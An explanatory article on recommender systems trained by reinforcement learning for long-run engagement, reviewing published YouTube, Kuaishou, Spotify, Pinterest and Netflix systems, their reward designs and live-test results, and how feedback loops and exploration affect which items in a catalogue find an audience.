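# Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement, and how they change the catalogue they draw on

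## What is a reinforcement-learning recommender, and what does it change by acting?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items, such as videos, songs, posts or products, to show a particular user from a collection too large to look through. The items it can choose from are its catalogue (many papers call this the corpus), and the people and firms that supply them are its providers. Most recommenders in commercial use are myopic, meaning that they predict a user's immediate response, such as a click or minutes watched, and show the items that score highest. Some platforms use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of decisions. Their recommenders learn to favour items that also lead to engagement later in the session or on the user's next visits.

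Training a recommender by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement only makes sense if today's recommendations affect how users behave later. They do, but they also affect things the training usually leaves out, such as which providers are still around next year.

### From the catalogue to the feed

Large recommenders work in stages because no platform can run its best prediction model over billions of items every time somebody opens an app. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement on a short-video platform with billions of users. Several retrieval systems search the catalogue for promising candidates, a ranking model scores the hundreds they find, and a packing stage arranges the final list for some variety and to serve the platform's other business goals. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov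 and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for the split. A ranker learns from examples that were already relevant to the user, so it predicts poorly for the many items that are not.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces these steps through the code that the social network X published in 2025. For each visit to the main timeline, X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. Filters remove posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. A model then predicts 15 probabilities for each remaining post, one for each kind of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with some adjustments. Under the default settings, for example, the score of a reply from an account the user does not follow is multiplied by 0.5625. After more filtering,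 X mixes the ranked posts with advertisements. X has not published the weights it uses in production, so outsiders can list the kinds of engagement it predicts but cannot tell which ones it rewards. Whatever the weights are, the score is myopic because it adds up only the predicted immediate reactions to one post.

Some newer systems merge the stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) presents a single generative model, partly trained by reinforcement learning, that produces recommendations directly. The merger is incomplete, however. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OneRec generates 512 candidates per request. It also reports that in a live test on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, OneRec's own top picks matched the older staged system (time in the app rose by 0.01%), and that the gain was 0.54% when a second model chose among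 the candidates.

After showing the list, the platform logs which items it showed and whether the user clicked, skipped, watched to the end or closed the app. It has no such record for items it did not show. This gap matters a lot because the next version of the recommender learns from the log.

### State, action, reward

Researchers usually write the recommender's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step the recommender receives a *state*, a description of the user that includes country, time of day and, most importantly, a summary of what the user has seen and how they reacted. It then takes an *action* by showing an item or a list of items. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. The user reacts, and the platform turns the reaction into a number called the *reward*. The user then moves to a new state, with probabilities that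 depend on both the old state and the action. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way and tests its method on the YouTube homepage. Each action in that paper is a whole list, so filling ten places in order from just 1,000 candidates allows nearly 10^30 possible actions.

A recommender's designers choose what counts as reward, and the choice varies between platforms. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) proposed a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling depth and speed of return for a shopping feed. The return term is a constant divided by the time until the next visit, so it is twice as large for a user who comes back after one day as for one who comes back after two. Working with music data, Matveev and colleagues gave one point for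 a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the user played, so a user who plays a song to the end without liking it produces a reward of 0.1.

A policy produces a stream of such rewards, and the *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), says how much the later ones count. It lies between 0 and 1. A reward one step ahead counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps ahead γ² times, and so on. The goal of training is a policy π that makes the expected discounted sum as large as possible:

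$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over all the ways users might react when the platform follows π. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the immediate reward, which returns us to the myopic recommender (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*). A long-horizon recommender has γ well above 0 and more than one step in the sum.

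In a made-up case with two items and two days, a user watches for 10 minutes today and 2 tomorrow if the platform shows her item A, or 8 today and 6 tomorrow if it shows her item B. A myopic recommender compares only today's minutes and picks A. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, A is worth 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 and B is worth 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 13.4, so a long-horizon recommender picks B. The two items tie at a discount factor of 0.5, and any higher value favours B. A real platform doesn't know tomorrow's minutes in advance. It has to estimate them from the histories of users who saw A and users who saw B, and most of the technical difficulty is in that estimation. B wins because it brings more minutes, and the calculation doesn't measure whether those minutes did the user any good.

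The length of the "long run" depends on what counts as a step and where the sum of rewards stops. Matveev and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 per track and ended the sum with the listening session. At that rate, a track 22 places later counts for about a tenth of its undiscounted value. This horizon extends beyond the next click but is far shorter than a month. To optimize engagement over weeks, a platform needs longer steps, a higher discount factor, or a reward that covers what happens after the session, such as Zou and colleagues' return term.

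The state is also incomplete. A user's next reaction depends partly on things the platform can't see, such as her mood, how tired she is, what she watched on another app and whether her bus has just come. Zou and colleagues remark that even a skip is hard to interpret, since it may mean casual browsing, indifference or annoyance. Engineers call the problem *partially observable*, because the recommender has only the history of what it showed and what the user did. The recommender treats two users with identical histories as being in the same state, even if one is delighted with the service and the other is about to delete it. A longer history helps, but it can't reveal anything that didn't affect the logged behaviour.

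### Bandits, and what "reinforcement learning" covers

A *contextual bandit*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is a simpler method that also learns by trial. It uses the user's current context to pick an item, then observes the reward and updates its estimates. It has to balance showing items that already look good against *exploration*, showing items whose appeal is uncertain to learn about them. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a bandit system of this kind that tested a pool on the order of ten million recent uploads with live users.

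A bandit differs from full reinforcement learning because it assumes its choices don't affect what comes next. Matveev and colleagues treat it as a single-step decision process, in which the next context doesn't depend on what the recommender just did. Zou and colleagues describe the same assumption as the user's interests staying the same or drifting smoothly, and they doubt that this holds in an endless feed. In the two-item case, a bandit might show B for a while to learn how many minutes it brings. Once it has settled on 10 for A and 8 for B, it will show A, without taking tomorrow's 6 minutes into account.

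A production system labelled "reinforcement learning" does not necessarily have a long horizon. Chen and colleagues report that a round of reinforcement learning has become standard in training generative recommenders, but that the usual reward is for predicting the one item the user picked next in the log. Matveev and colleagues make a similar complaint about OneRec, saying that its training aligns the generator with the platform's ranker and does not optimise long-term reward. Conversely, a system can pursue long-term engagement without the label. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest built rewards for deeper sessions and new uses of the site that do not depend on any one kind of model, and deployed them on several parts of the platform. To tell whether a recommender plans ahead, one has to check what it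 rewards and how far into the future it adds up those rewards.

### Three sizes of catalogue

"The recommender narrows what people see" can mean at least three things, and they can move in opposite directions.

The whole catalogue is everything the platform could recommend. It grows with every upload, and most of it may never reach anybody. The *discoverable catalogue* is the part that finds an audience. Su and colleagues define it as the number of items that receive more than X positive interactions within a period Y, counted only after any special promotion has ended. In their short-run measurements, X was 100 or 1,000 and Y was seven days. Counting only after promotion ends means that an item has to hold its audience in open competition with everything else, so a platform can't enlarge its discoverable catalogue just by pushing every new video at enough people.

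What one user sees, perhaps a hundred items in a week, is a poor guide to the discoverable catalogue. A million users who each see 100 different items could all be seeing the same 100, or as many as 100 million between them. Everyone's feed can look varied even if the platform mostly shows a small set of hits. It is also possible for each user to stay within one niche on a platform that supports thousands.

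### Three loops

The usual mathematical model has one user and a fixed catalogue. Ie and colleagues explicitly assume that the catalogue is fixed, and Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) observe in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most reinforcement-learning work on recommenders optimises for one user in isolation. A real platform has millions of users drawing on the same items, and its recommendations change the conditions for later ones in three main ways.

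In the data loop, a recommender's choices shape the log that the next model trains on. Users can react only to what they are shown, so the log holds plenty of evidence about the items the platform already favours and very little about the rest. The next model then favours the same items again, with more confidence. A good video that got no early showings stays unproven, so it is less likely to be shown later. A myopic recommender that retrains on its own log creates the same loop without reinforcement learning. In the simulated online shop of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), regular retraining on past purchases concentrated sales on a small set of items under most of the recommenders tested.

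The provider loop runs through the people who make the items. Boutilier and colleagues assume that providers leave when their engagement falls below a level called their *viability threshold*. Suppose someone who makes chess videos needs 1,000 viewers a week to continue. The recommender sends him 900 and shows something else to another hundred people, who would have liked his videos almost as much. He quits, and the 900 lose him, even though every recommendation was the best available match for the user who received it. A myopic recommender is again enough to cause this. A long-horizon one doesn't automatically avoid it, because a sum of rewards for one user doesn't include what other users lose when a provider leaves. Providers who stay may also change what they make in response to what the recommender shows.

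The preference loop runs through the users themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a recommender that pursues engagement while its recommendations shape users' opinions and behaviour, which can in turn influence what it recommends later. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants that is caused by what the user was shown. A myopic recommender can also cause one, but only as a by-product, since its objective counts only the user's present reaction. A long-horizon objective also counts what happens afterwards. In the earlier example, showing item B adds 6 minutes to tomorrow's watch time. The user may come back because B was the first part of a good lecture and she wants to see the second, or because B gave her a taste for something the platform can supply without end and that she would rather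 not have acquired. A recommender whose reward is watch time will learn to show B in either case.

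## How do platforms train recommenders for long-run engagement, and what do they gain?

Between 2018 and 2023, engineers at YouTube, Kuaishou and Spotify published long-horizon recommenders tested on real users. All of them had to estimate a recommendation's long-term value from records produced by an older recommender. Most of the gains they reported are fractions of a percent, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, that is still a lot of viewing. Most of the live tests changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of each gain came from optimizing for long-run engagement.

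### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained one of the retrieval systems that propose videos for YouTube's homepage and the panel beside each video. It chooses among millions of videos.

A neural network reads the user's history and turns it into a list of numbers, s. Each video a has its own list, v_a, and the product of the two lists is large when the video suits the user. A formula called a softmax converts these products into probabilities that add up to one:

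$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{s \cdot v_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{s \cdot v_{a'}}}$$

This is the policy. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, improves it by changing the network's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_{t} R_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

Here R_t is the total reward that followed the recommendation made at step t, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that makes that recommendation more likely. Training goes through the logged recommendations and pushes up the probability of each one in proportion to the reward that followed it. A video that led to 40 minutes of viewing gets four times the push of one that led to 10. The resulting direction of change in the parameters is the *policy gradient*.

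The formula is correct only if the recommendations in the log came from the policy being trained. At YouTube they came from earlier versions of that policy and from other recommenders that behaved very differently. If an old policy showed one video ten times as often as another, the first video gets ten times as many pushes, whether or not users liked it more.

A small simulation in the paper shows how much damage this can do. It has ten items, numbered 1 to 10, and each item's reward equals its number. The old policy favours the worst items, choosing item 1 with probability 10/55 and item 10 with probability 1/55. Without a correction, training settles on probabilities proportional to each item's reward times its old probability. Item 10 has ten times the reward of item 1 but was chosen a tenth as often, so both end up with a probability of about 4.5%. The mediocre items 5 and 6 become the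 most likely, at about 13.6% each. The average reward rises from 4 under the old policy to 5.5, while always choosing item 10 would give 10.

The remedy, *off-policy correction*, multiplies each push by a weight, the new policy's probability of making that recommendation divided by the old policy's:

$$\omega = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

The old policy is written β (beta). If the new policy starts by giving every item a 10% chance, each rare record of item 10 counts 5.5 times and each common record of item 1 counts 0.55 times. With this weighting, training in the simulation converged on always choosing item 10. Weighting can't correct for an item that the old policy never showed, because there are no records of it.

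Applying this at YouTube took two compromises. A recommendation's later reward also depends on what the platform recommended afterwards, so an exact correction would have to multiply the ratios for all the later steps too. That product can become so large that a few records dominate the training. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation, which makes the estimate slightly biased but much steadier, and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They also had to estimate β, because several recommenders had filled the log, some of them outside the team's control. To do this, they trained a second softmax to predict which video this mixture would have shown.

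There was still a mismatch between the method and the page. The corrected policy looks for the single best item, whereas YouTube shows several at once. Chen and colleagues therefore treated a page as K independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. The chance that an item appears somewhere on the page is then 1 − (1 − π)^K, and the rate at which this chance grows with π gives an extra multiplier for each push:

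$$\lambda_K = K\,(1-\pi(a|s))^{K-1}$$

With YouTube's setting of K = 16, an item with a 1% probability per draw appears on about 15% of pages and has a multiplier of 13.8, so training raises its probability strongly. At 20% per draw, it appears on 97% of pages and the multiplier is about 0.56. At 50%, the multiplier is practically zero. Once an item is almost sure to make the page, training barely changes its probability, so other good items can gain. A second ten-item simulation had rewards of 10, 9 and eight 1s, and a page with two places. The ordinary correction put nearly all the probability on the best item, while the top-K version also gave the second-best a substantial share. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one item per page and that an item's value doesn't depend on its neighbours.

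In the live tests, the reward covered the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation. YouTube first added data from a small amount of exploration, and viewing time rose by 0.07%. It then added the off-policy correction. Viewing time did not change significantly, but users watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of proposals from outside the most-proposed videos nearly tripled. Finally, it switched to the top-K correction, which raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%. These figures can't be added into a total because YouTube adopted each change before testing the next, which made each stage both the control and the source of training data for the one after it.

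These experiments also don't measure the value of a long horizon. The control and the test model always had the same reward over the same hours, so the tests compare ways of learning from a log. The ten-item simulations don't model the future at all, and a policy trained with this gradient to maximize immediate clicks would need the same corrections.

### SlateQ, and a test against a myopic twin

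The year after, also at YouTube, Ie and colleagues did compare a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one. Their method, SlateQ, estimates what each choice is worth. The *value* of an action, usually written Q, is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected afterwards. Learning a separate value for every possible list is hopeless, given how many lists there are, so SlateQ builds the value of a list from the values of its items:

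$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i|s,A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i)$$

A is the list, P(i|s,A) is the probability that the user picks item i from it, and Q̄(s,i) is the long-run value of the user consuming item i. The two items in the earlier example were worth 11.8 and 13.4 minutes over two days. If a user shown both has a 50% chance of picking the first, a 30% chance of picking the second and a 20% chance of leaving, which is worth nothing, the list is worth 0.5 × 11.8 + 0.3 × 13.4 = 9.92 minutes.

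The equation assumes that the user picks at most one item from the list, and that what follows depends only on the item picked. The first assumption is close to the truth on YouTube, where people watch one video at a time and the platform logs a return to the list as a new event. The second is more doubtful, because a thumbnail the user doesn't click can still annoy her or make her curious about something she looks up the next day. Ie and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect such effects to be small compared with those of the video she watches.

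To learn the item values, SlateQ uses *temporal-difference learning*, which updates one estimate with the help of the next, so that training need not wait for the whole future to unfold. Suppose a user watches item i, which earns reward r, and later returns in state s′ to a new list A′. The updated estimate for item i moves towards

$$r + \gamma \sum_{j \in A'} P(j|s',A')\,\bar{Q}(s',j)$$

which is the reward already in hand plus the discounted value of the next page as the model currently sees it. To build a page, the ranker multiplies each candidate's predicted appeal by its long-run value and sorts by the result. (An exact method for finding the best list exists, based on linear programming, but YouTube's live test used the simple sort.)

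These values assume that the existing recommender will make all later choices. Choosing recommendations by these values improves the current policy by one step, and the platform can then collect new data and repeat. This *policy improvement* is less ambitious than solving for the best possible long-run plan. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from Meta, takes the same one-step approach in a system that allocates recommendation slots by auction.

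In a simulated environment with 5,000 users, the version of SlateQ that later went live produced 168.4 units of engagement per user, compared with 166.3 for a myopic recommender and 159.2 for random lists. The most thorough version, which searched for the best policy and the best lists, reached 174.6 by choosing higher-quality items, which kept sessions going longer in that simulation. SlateQ also beat the myopic recommender, by 166.8 to 163.6, when the way simulated users picked items did not match the model's assumptions.

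The live test ran for three weeks on the YouTube homepage. It compared two rankers with the same network structure and inputs, one scoring videos by the immediate engagement they were likely to produce and the other by long-run value. This is about as close as any published test of a deployed system comes to isolating the effect of the planning horizon. Users of the long-horizon ranker consistently spent more time engaged per session, and the difference was statistically significant. The test therefore supports the claim that planning ahead raises engagement, but Ie and colleagues plotted the gain over time without stating an overall percentage.

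### Rewarding the return visit

Time spent today is a roundabout way to pursue retention. Kuaishou, whose short-video app has hundreds of millions of daily users, tried rewarding the return itself. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, present the method, RLUR (reinforcement learning for user retention). It measures the gap between a user's last request in one session and the first request of the next, and it learns to make these gaps short. The quantity to minimise is

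$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i$$

where T_i is the gap after session i. The discount factor is 0.95 per session. Within a session there is no discounting, because a user may make many requests before leaving, and a discount of 0.95 at each of twenty requests would shrink the gap at the end to 36% of its size.

RLUR selects videos indirectly, by weighting the predictions of eight models Kuaishou already had. For each candidate video, these models predict reactions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. At each request, RLUR chooses eight weights between 0 and 4, and the platform adds up the weighted predictions and shows the six videos with the highest totals. Choosing eight numbers is far easier to learn than choosing among millions of videos, but it means the policy can only change how much each predicted reaction counts.

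Return visits are hard to use as a reward, partly because the signal arrives hours or days after the videos that may have caused it, and only once per session. Cai and colleagues added two rewards that arrive sooner. One is the watch time and number of interactions at each request, which tend to go with quicker returns. The other is a bonus for unfamiliar situations, to encourage exploration. They trained one network to match the output of a fixed, random network, and used its error as the bonus, since the error is larger for user histories that were rare in its training. They estimate these quick rewards separately from return time and give the two estimates equal weight. Because of the long delay, the policy has often changed by the time a return is recorded. A further adjustment is meant to give records less influence the more the new policy differs from the one that produced them.

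Return times are also noisy, because exams, holidays and news events can delay people regardless of the recommendations. RLUR therefore compares each gap between visits with a baseline predicted for that session. It takes a cut-off time T, within which 60% of returns happen, estimates the probability p that the user will be back by then, and divides the gap by (1 − p) × T. If the cut-off is 10 hours, a user with an 80% chance of returning by then has a baseline of 2 hours, so a gap of 3 hours scores 1.5, which is disappointing. For a user with a 20% chance, the baseline is 8 hours and the same gap scores 0.375, which is very good. Scores are capped at 3 so that a single long absence doesn't outweigh everything else.

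The last problem is bias between groups of users. Heavy users return quickly whatever the platform shows them, and they produce most of the data, so a single policy would mostly learn their habits. Kuaishou trained one policy for highly active users and another for the rest.

An offline simulator built from a public Kuaishou dataset gives a rough idea of how much each part of RLUR contributes. A stripped-down version that optimised only for the next return produced an average gap of 2.001 days between visits. Counting later returns as well, with a discount factor of 0.9, shortened the gap by about an hour, to 1.961 days. Adding the remedies for delay, noise and bias shortened it by a further hour and forty minutes, to 1.892 days, so making the reward easier to learn from helped more in this simulator than extending it to later returns.

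The live test ran for more than 100 days and compared RLUR with a standard search method that tunes the ranking weights by trial and error. RLUR raised how often users opened the app by 0.450% and the number of daily users by 0.2%. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seventh-day retention by 0.063%. Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01% change in retention is significant on such platforms. The gains grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply over the next 20 and then levelled off. Because the control differed in its algorithm as well as its horizon, the gains can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone.

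### Spotify's simpler route to sixty days

Reinforcement learning gets harder as the horizon lengthens, because each recommendation accounts for less of the outcome. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) compare measuring a recommendation's long-term effect to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to lifetime health. Even a large, lasting change to Spotify's recommendations is often hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in how much people listen. They also point out that if somebody is still listening to a podcast after two months, the credit could belong to the recommendation that introduced it or to any later one that brought it up again. They add that different teams run the homepage, the search page and the playlists, each with its own short-term target.

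They set up the full problem as reinforcement learning, then simplified it by assuming that a recommendation's long-run benefit comes from the user forming a habit of listening to the recommended podcast. This let them calculate the benefit in parts. Spotify already had models that predict whether a user will try a show. A summary of the user's history with the show records how familiar she is with it, and trying the show changes that summary. A new "stickiness" model predicts how much the change adds to her listening over the following 60 days.

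Suppose a listener has a 30% chance of trying a true-crime podcast and a 20% chance of trying a history podcast. A myopic recommender shows her the true-crime podcast because she is more likely to try it. But if trying it would add 2 hours of listening over the next 60 days, and trying the history podcast would add 5, the expected gains are 0.6 hours for true crime and 1 hour for history, so a long-horizon recommender shows her the history podcast. These numbers are invented, but Maystre and colleagues report that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. They attribute much of the system's success to this mismatch.

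This is again one step of policy improvement, implemented as an ordinary recommender with an extra prediction. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, an abstract from an earlier stage of the work, refers to "simple, testable recommender system prototypes". This simplicity makes 60 days feasible. In illustrative offline experiments, the structured model needed up to 120,000 times less data than a general-purpose approach.

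In one A/B test, listening time that Spotify could attribute to recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days among users whose recommendations the change affected. This figure isn't directly comparable to YouTube's 0.85%, which covers all viewing. It also doesn't show whether the podcasts displaced something else those users would have played. A larger experiment found significant improvements for the app as a whole, so the extra listening was probably not all displacement. Spotify went on to use the approach for hundreds of millions of listeners.

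### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

Matveev and colleagues later extended the original YouTube method by keeping up to ten factors in the product of ratios, where YouTube had kept one. Ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58, so a few records could dominate, and they capped the product at 0.5 to prevent this. They used a public music dataset with five billion interactions. By their preferred estimate, the average discounted reward per listening session was 0.6306 with ten factors, 0.6250 with one and 0.6184 for a myopic model trained on tracks that users had liked or played to the end.

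These numbers are uncertain because no user ever heard the new policy's choices. Its estimated advantage over the myopic model is 0.2% in a simulation of user responses, 10% from reweighted logs, and 2% from a combination of the two, which is the preferred estimate. All three favour the long-horizon policy, but they differ too much to show whether its advantage is negligible or large. Matveev and colleagues also tried leaving the myopic model unchanged and simulating several possible eight-track sessions before each recommendation. This did as well as the policy trained by reinforcement learning. But the same simulator was used to choose the tracks and to evaluate them, so the result may partly reflect a good fit to the simulator rather than to real users.

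Pinterest and Netflix instead account for long-run engagement in the reward rather than in the algorithm. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest chose its rewards. Its engineers looked at people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the two previous weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the engineers examined what these people had done on the day in between. Of roughly a thousand candidate signals, the best predictors of becoming a regular user were saving pins, following chains of related pins and engaging deeply with varied content. Glancing at many categories was at first associated with becoming a regular user, but the association turned negative once the engineers allowed for how much each person had been browsing.

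Pinterest turned these findings into three rewards. The first is a discounted count of saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session. The second penalizes pins that users open and abandon almost at once. The third rewards engagement with a topic outside the user's established interests. Pinterest needs no policy gradient to use them, because an ordinary ranking model can learn to predict such outcomes alongside clicks, or give extra weight to examples that show them. In live tests of three to four weeks on the home feed, the first reward increased sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%.

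Pinterest at first penalised any exit within one second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but retention among less active users began to fall. A half-second threshold worked better for them. In a second month-long test, with separate thresholds for less active users and everyone else, total time on the site rose by 0.35% and retention trends were positive for both groups.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker at Netflix built on a large language model, which takes a member's viewing history as text. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each past engagement, such as watching a film to the end, is associated with returning to the service or exploring more of it. The ranker learns to predict what members choose, but training multiplies the loss on each example by a weight based on these estimates, so choices that tend to precede a long membership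 count for more. If one viewing has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 0.5, the same prediction error adds four times as much to the loss for the first as for the second.

In early experiments at Netflix, full reinforcement learning brought additional gains over ordinary fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues chose the weighted loss because it is simpler, more stable and takes less compute to train. Rawat (2026) notes more generally, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting point and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec improved the company's core metric by 0.006%, a statistically significant amount at that scale. Because the test compared GenRec with an older ranker of a completely different design, the improvement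 can't be credited to the long-run rewards in particular.

Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning in its generative recommenders. The first version, *OneRec* (2025), increased watch time by 1.21% over the older staged system. A further training stage, which teaches the generator to favour outputs that a reward model scores highly, raised the gain to 1.68%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares learning from a reward model with learning from users' actual reactions. Both methods increased time in the app and interactions such as likes, but the reward model produced the larger gain in interactions, while learning from users' reactions added more time. *PIT* (2026) still uses OneRec-V2 as Kuaishou's production baseline. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a version for Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, with separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos. Generative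 retrieval supplies 57% of what users see there.

| Source | Compared with | Main live results |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* | Older staged system | Watch time +1.68% |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, with reward-model selection | Older staged system | Time in app +0.54% on Kuaishou and +1.24% on its Lite app; seven-day lifetime +0.05% and +0.08% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | First-generation OneRec | Time in app +0.467% on Kuaishou and +0.741% on Lite |
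| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | OneRec with a single decoder | Time in app +0.37%; users retained on day 7 +0.19% |

"Seven-day lifetime", Kuaishou's indicator of longer-term retention, is used to judge these systems, but as Matveev and colleagues object, the systems mostly aren't trained to improve it. A recommender can improve retention over a week without planning ahead, by getting better at predicting what people like now.

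### How far ahead deployed systems look

For most of these systems, the "long run" is fairly short. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender had a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. SlateQ's live version counted engagement over several homepage visits, discounted by the time between them, up to an undisclosed limit of some days. RLUR's horizon depends on how often the user opens the app. It discounts the gaps between sessions by 0.95 per session, so a gap about fourteen sessions away counts half as much as the next one. Fourteen sessions take roughly five days for someone who opens the app three times a day and two weeks for someone who opens it once a day. Pinterest's training data pairs each recommendation with what the same user did later that day. Spotify has the longest horizon, 60 days, which it reached by following only one show at a time.

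Pinterest and Netflix reward their recommenders for signals that correlate with people returning in later weeks, so they target longer-term engagement than the rewards measure directly. This works as long as the signals still predict returns once a recommender is trained on them.

All these objectives also take the catalogue as given. Spotify's stickiness model, for example, estimates whether a listener will keep coming back for new episodes, but not whether the recommendations will bring the podcast enough listeners for its makers to keep producing them. Netflix and Kwai come closest to an exception by adjusting exposure directly. Netflix uses some of its reward weights to balance films, games, live events and podcasts, and Kwai reserves part of its retrieval for new videos. These adjustments change which items get an audience today, but neither company's training objective estimates how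 they will affect the later supply of items.

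## How does a recommender narrow its own catalogue, and what does exploration restore?

A platform's discoverable catalogue can shrink even if every provider stays and uploads keep coming. The data loop alone can cause this, because the next model's training data contains no evidence in favour of an item that nobody has seen.

### How bad luck becomes permanent

Suppose two new videos are equally good, and each would please half of the people who saw it. The platform shows each one to four people. Video A pleases three of them and video B pleases one, so the model estimates their appeal at 75% and 25%. A myopic recommender now shows only A. As more people watch A, its estimate drifts down towards the true 50%, which is still well above 25%. Even eight misses in a row would only bring A level with B. B's estimate stays at 25% because nobody sees it any more, so the platform never learns that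 it underrated B. B's bad luck isn't unusual, since a video that pleases half its viewers will please at most one of its first four about 31% of the time.

Exploration gives B another chance. A common method is to add a bonus to each item's score that shrinks as the item gets more showings. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, give a simple version that Pinterest uses:

$$\text{bonus}_i = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta n_i}}$$

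Here n_i is the number of times the platform has shown item i, α sets the strength of exploration, and β sets how fast the bonus fades. With α at 0.8 and β at 1, B scores 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 after its four showings. Once A has been shown 100 times and its estimate has settled at 50%, it scores 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58. The recommender therefore tries B again, and if half of the new viewers like it, B's estimate recovers.

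Real logs omit most of the possible pairs of users and items. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a month of data from Kuaishou, with 27,285 users, 32 million videos and 322 million ordinary recommendations. Those users and videos form about 874 billion possible pairs, so the log covers less than 0.04% of them. To collect some data that didn't depend on the recommender's choices, Kuaishou sometimes replaced a video in the feed with one drawn at random from a set of 7,583. It did this 1.19 million times in about two weeks, or roughly 156 times per video. Showing all 32 million videos at random that often would take 5 billion showings, more than fifteen times the number of ordinary recommendations in the log, so platforms have to be selective about what they explore.

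### Simulations with fixed and changing tastes

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a platform on which users' tastes never change, so any narrowing has to come from the recommender. At each step, ten new items arrive and each of the 100 users consumes one item they have not consumed before. Users have a good but imperfect idea of what they will enjoy, and they favour items near the top of the list. The simulation compares four standard recommenders, which rank items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by what the user's friends consumed, or by patterns in everybody's past consumption (matrix factorization). It also includes two benchmarks, one that recommends at random and one, called "ideal", that uses each user's true tastes.

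Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. Two users who have each consumed ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or about 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the relevant quantity is the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produces.

When the recommenders trained once, halfway through, users' choices became slightly more alike than ideal, then gradually returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing for all four recommenders, without a matching gain in users' enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment, compared with the ideal, were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. Matrix factorization and the attribute-based recommender made users about equally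 alike, but matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items, so similarity between users does not reliably indicate how much of the catalogue users consume.

*T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for such simulations, reports a rebuilt version of this experiment with 400 trials per recommender. Repeated training again made users much more alike than a single training did. This is weaker support than it sounds because the original description left some details open, such as what happens to new items after their first appearance, and the toolkit's developers rejected many versions before choosing the one that came closest to the original results.

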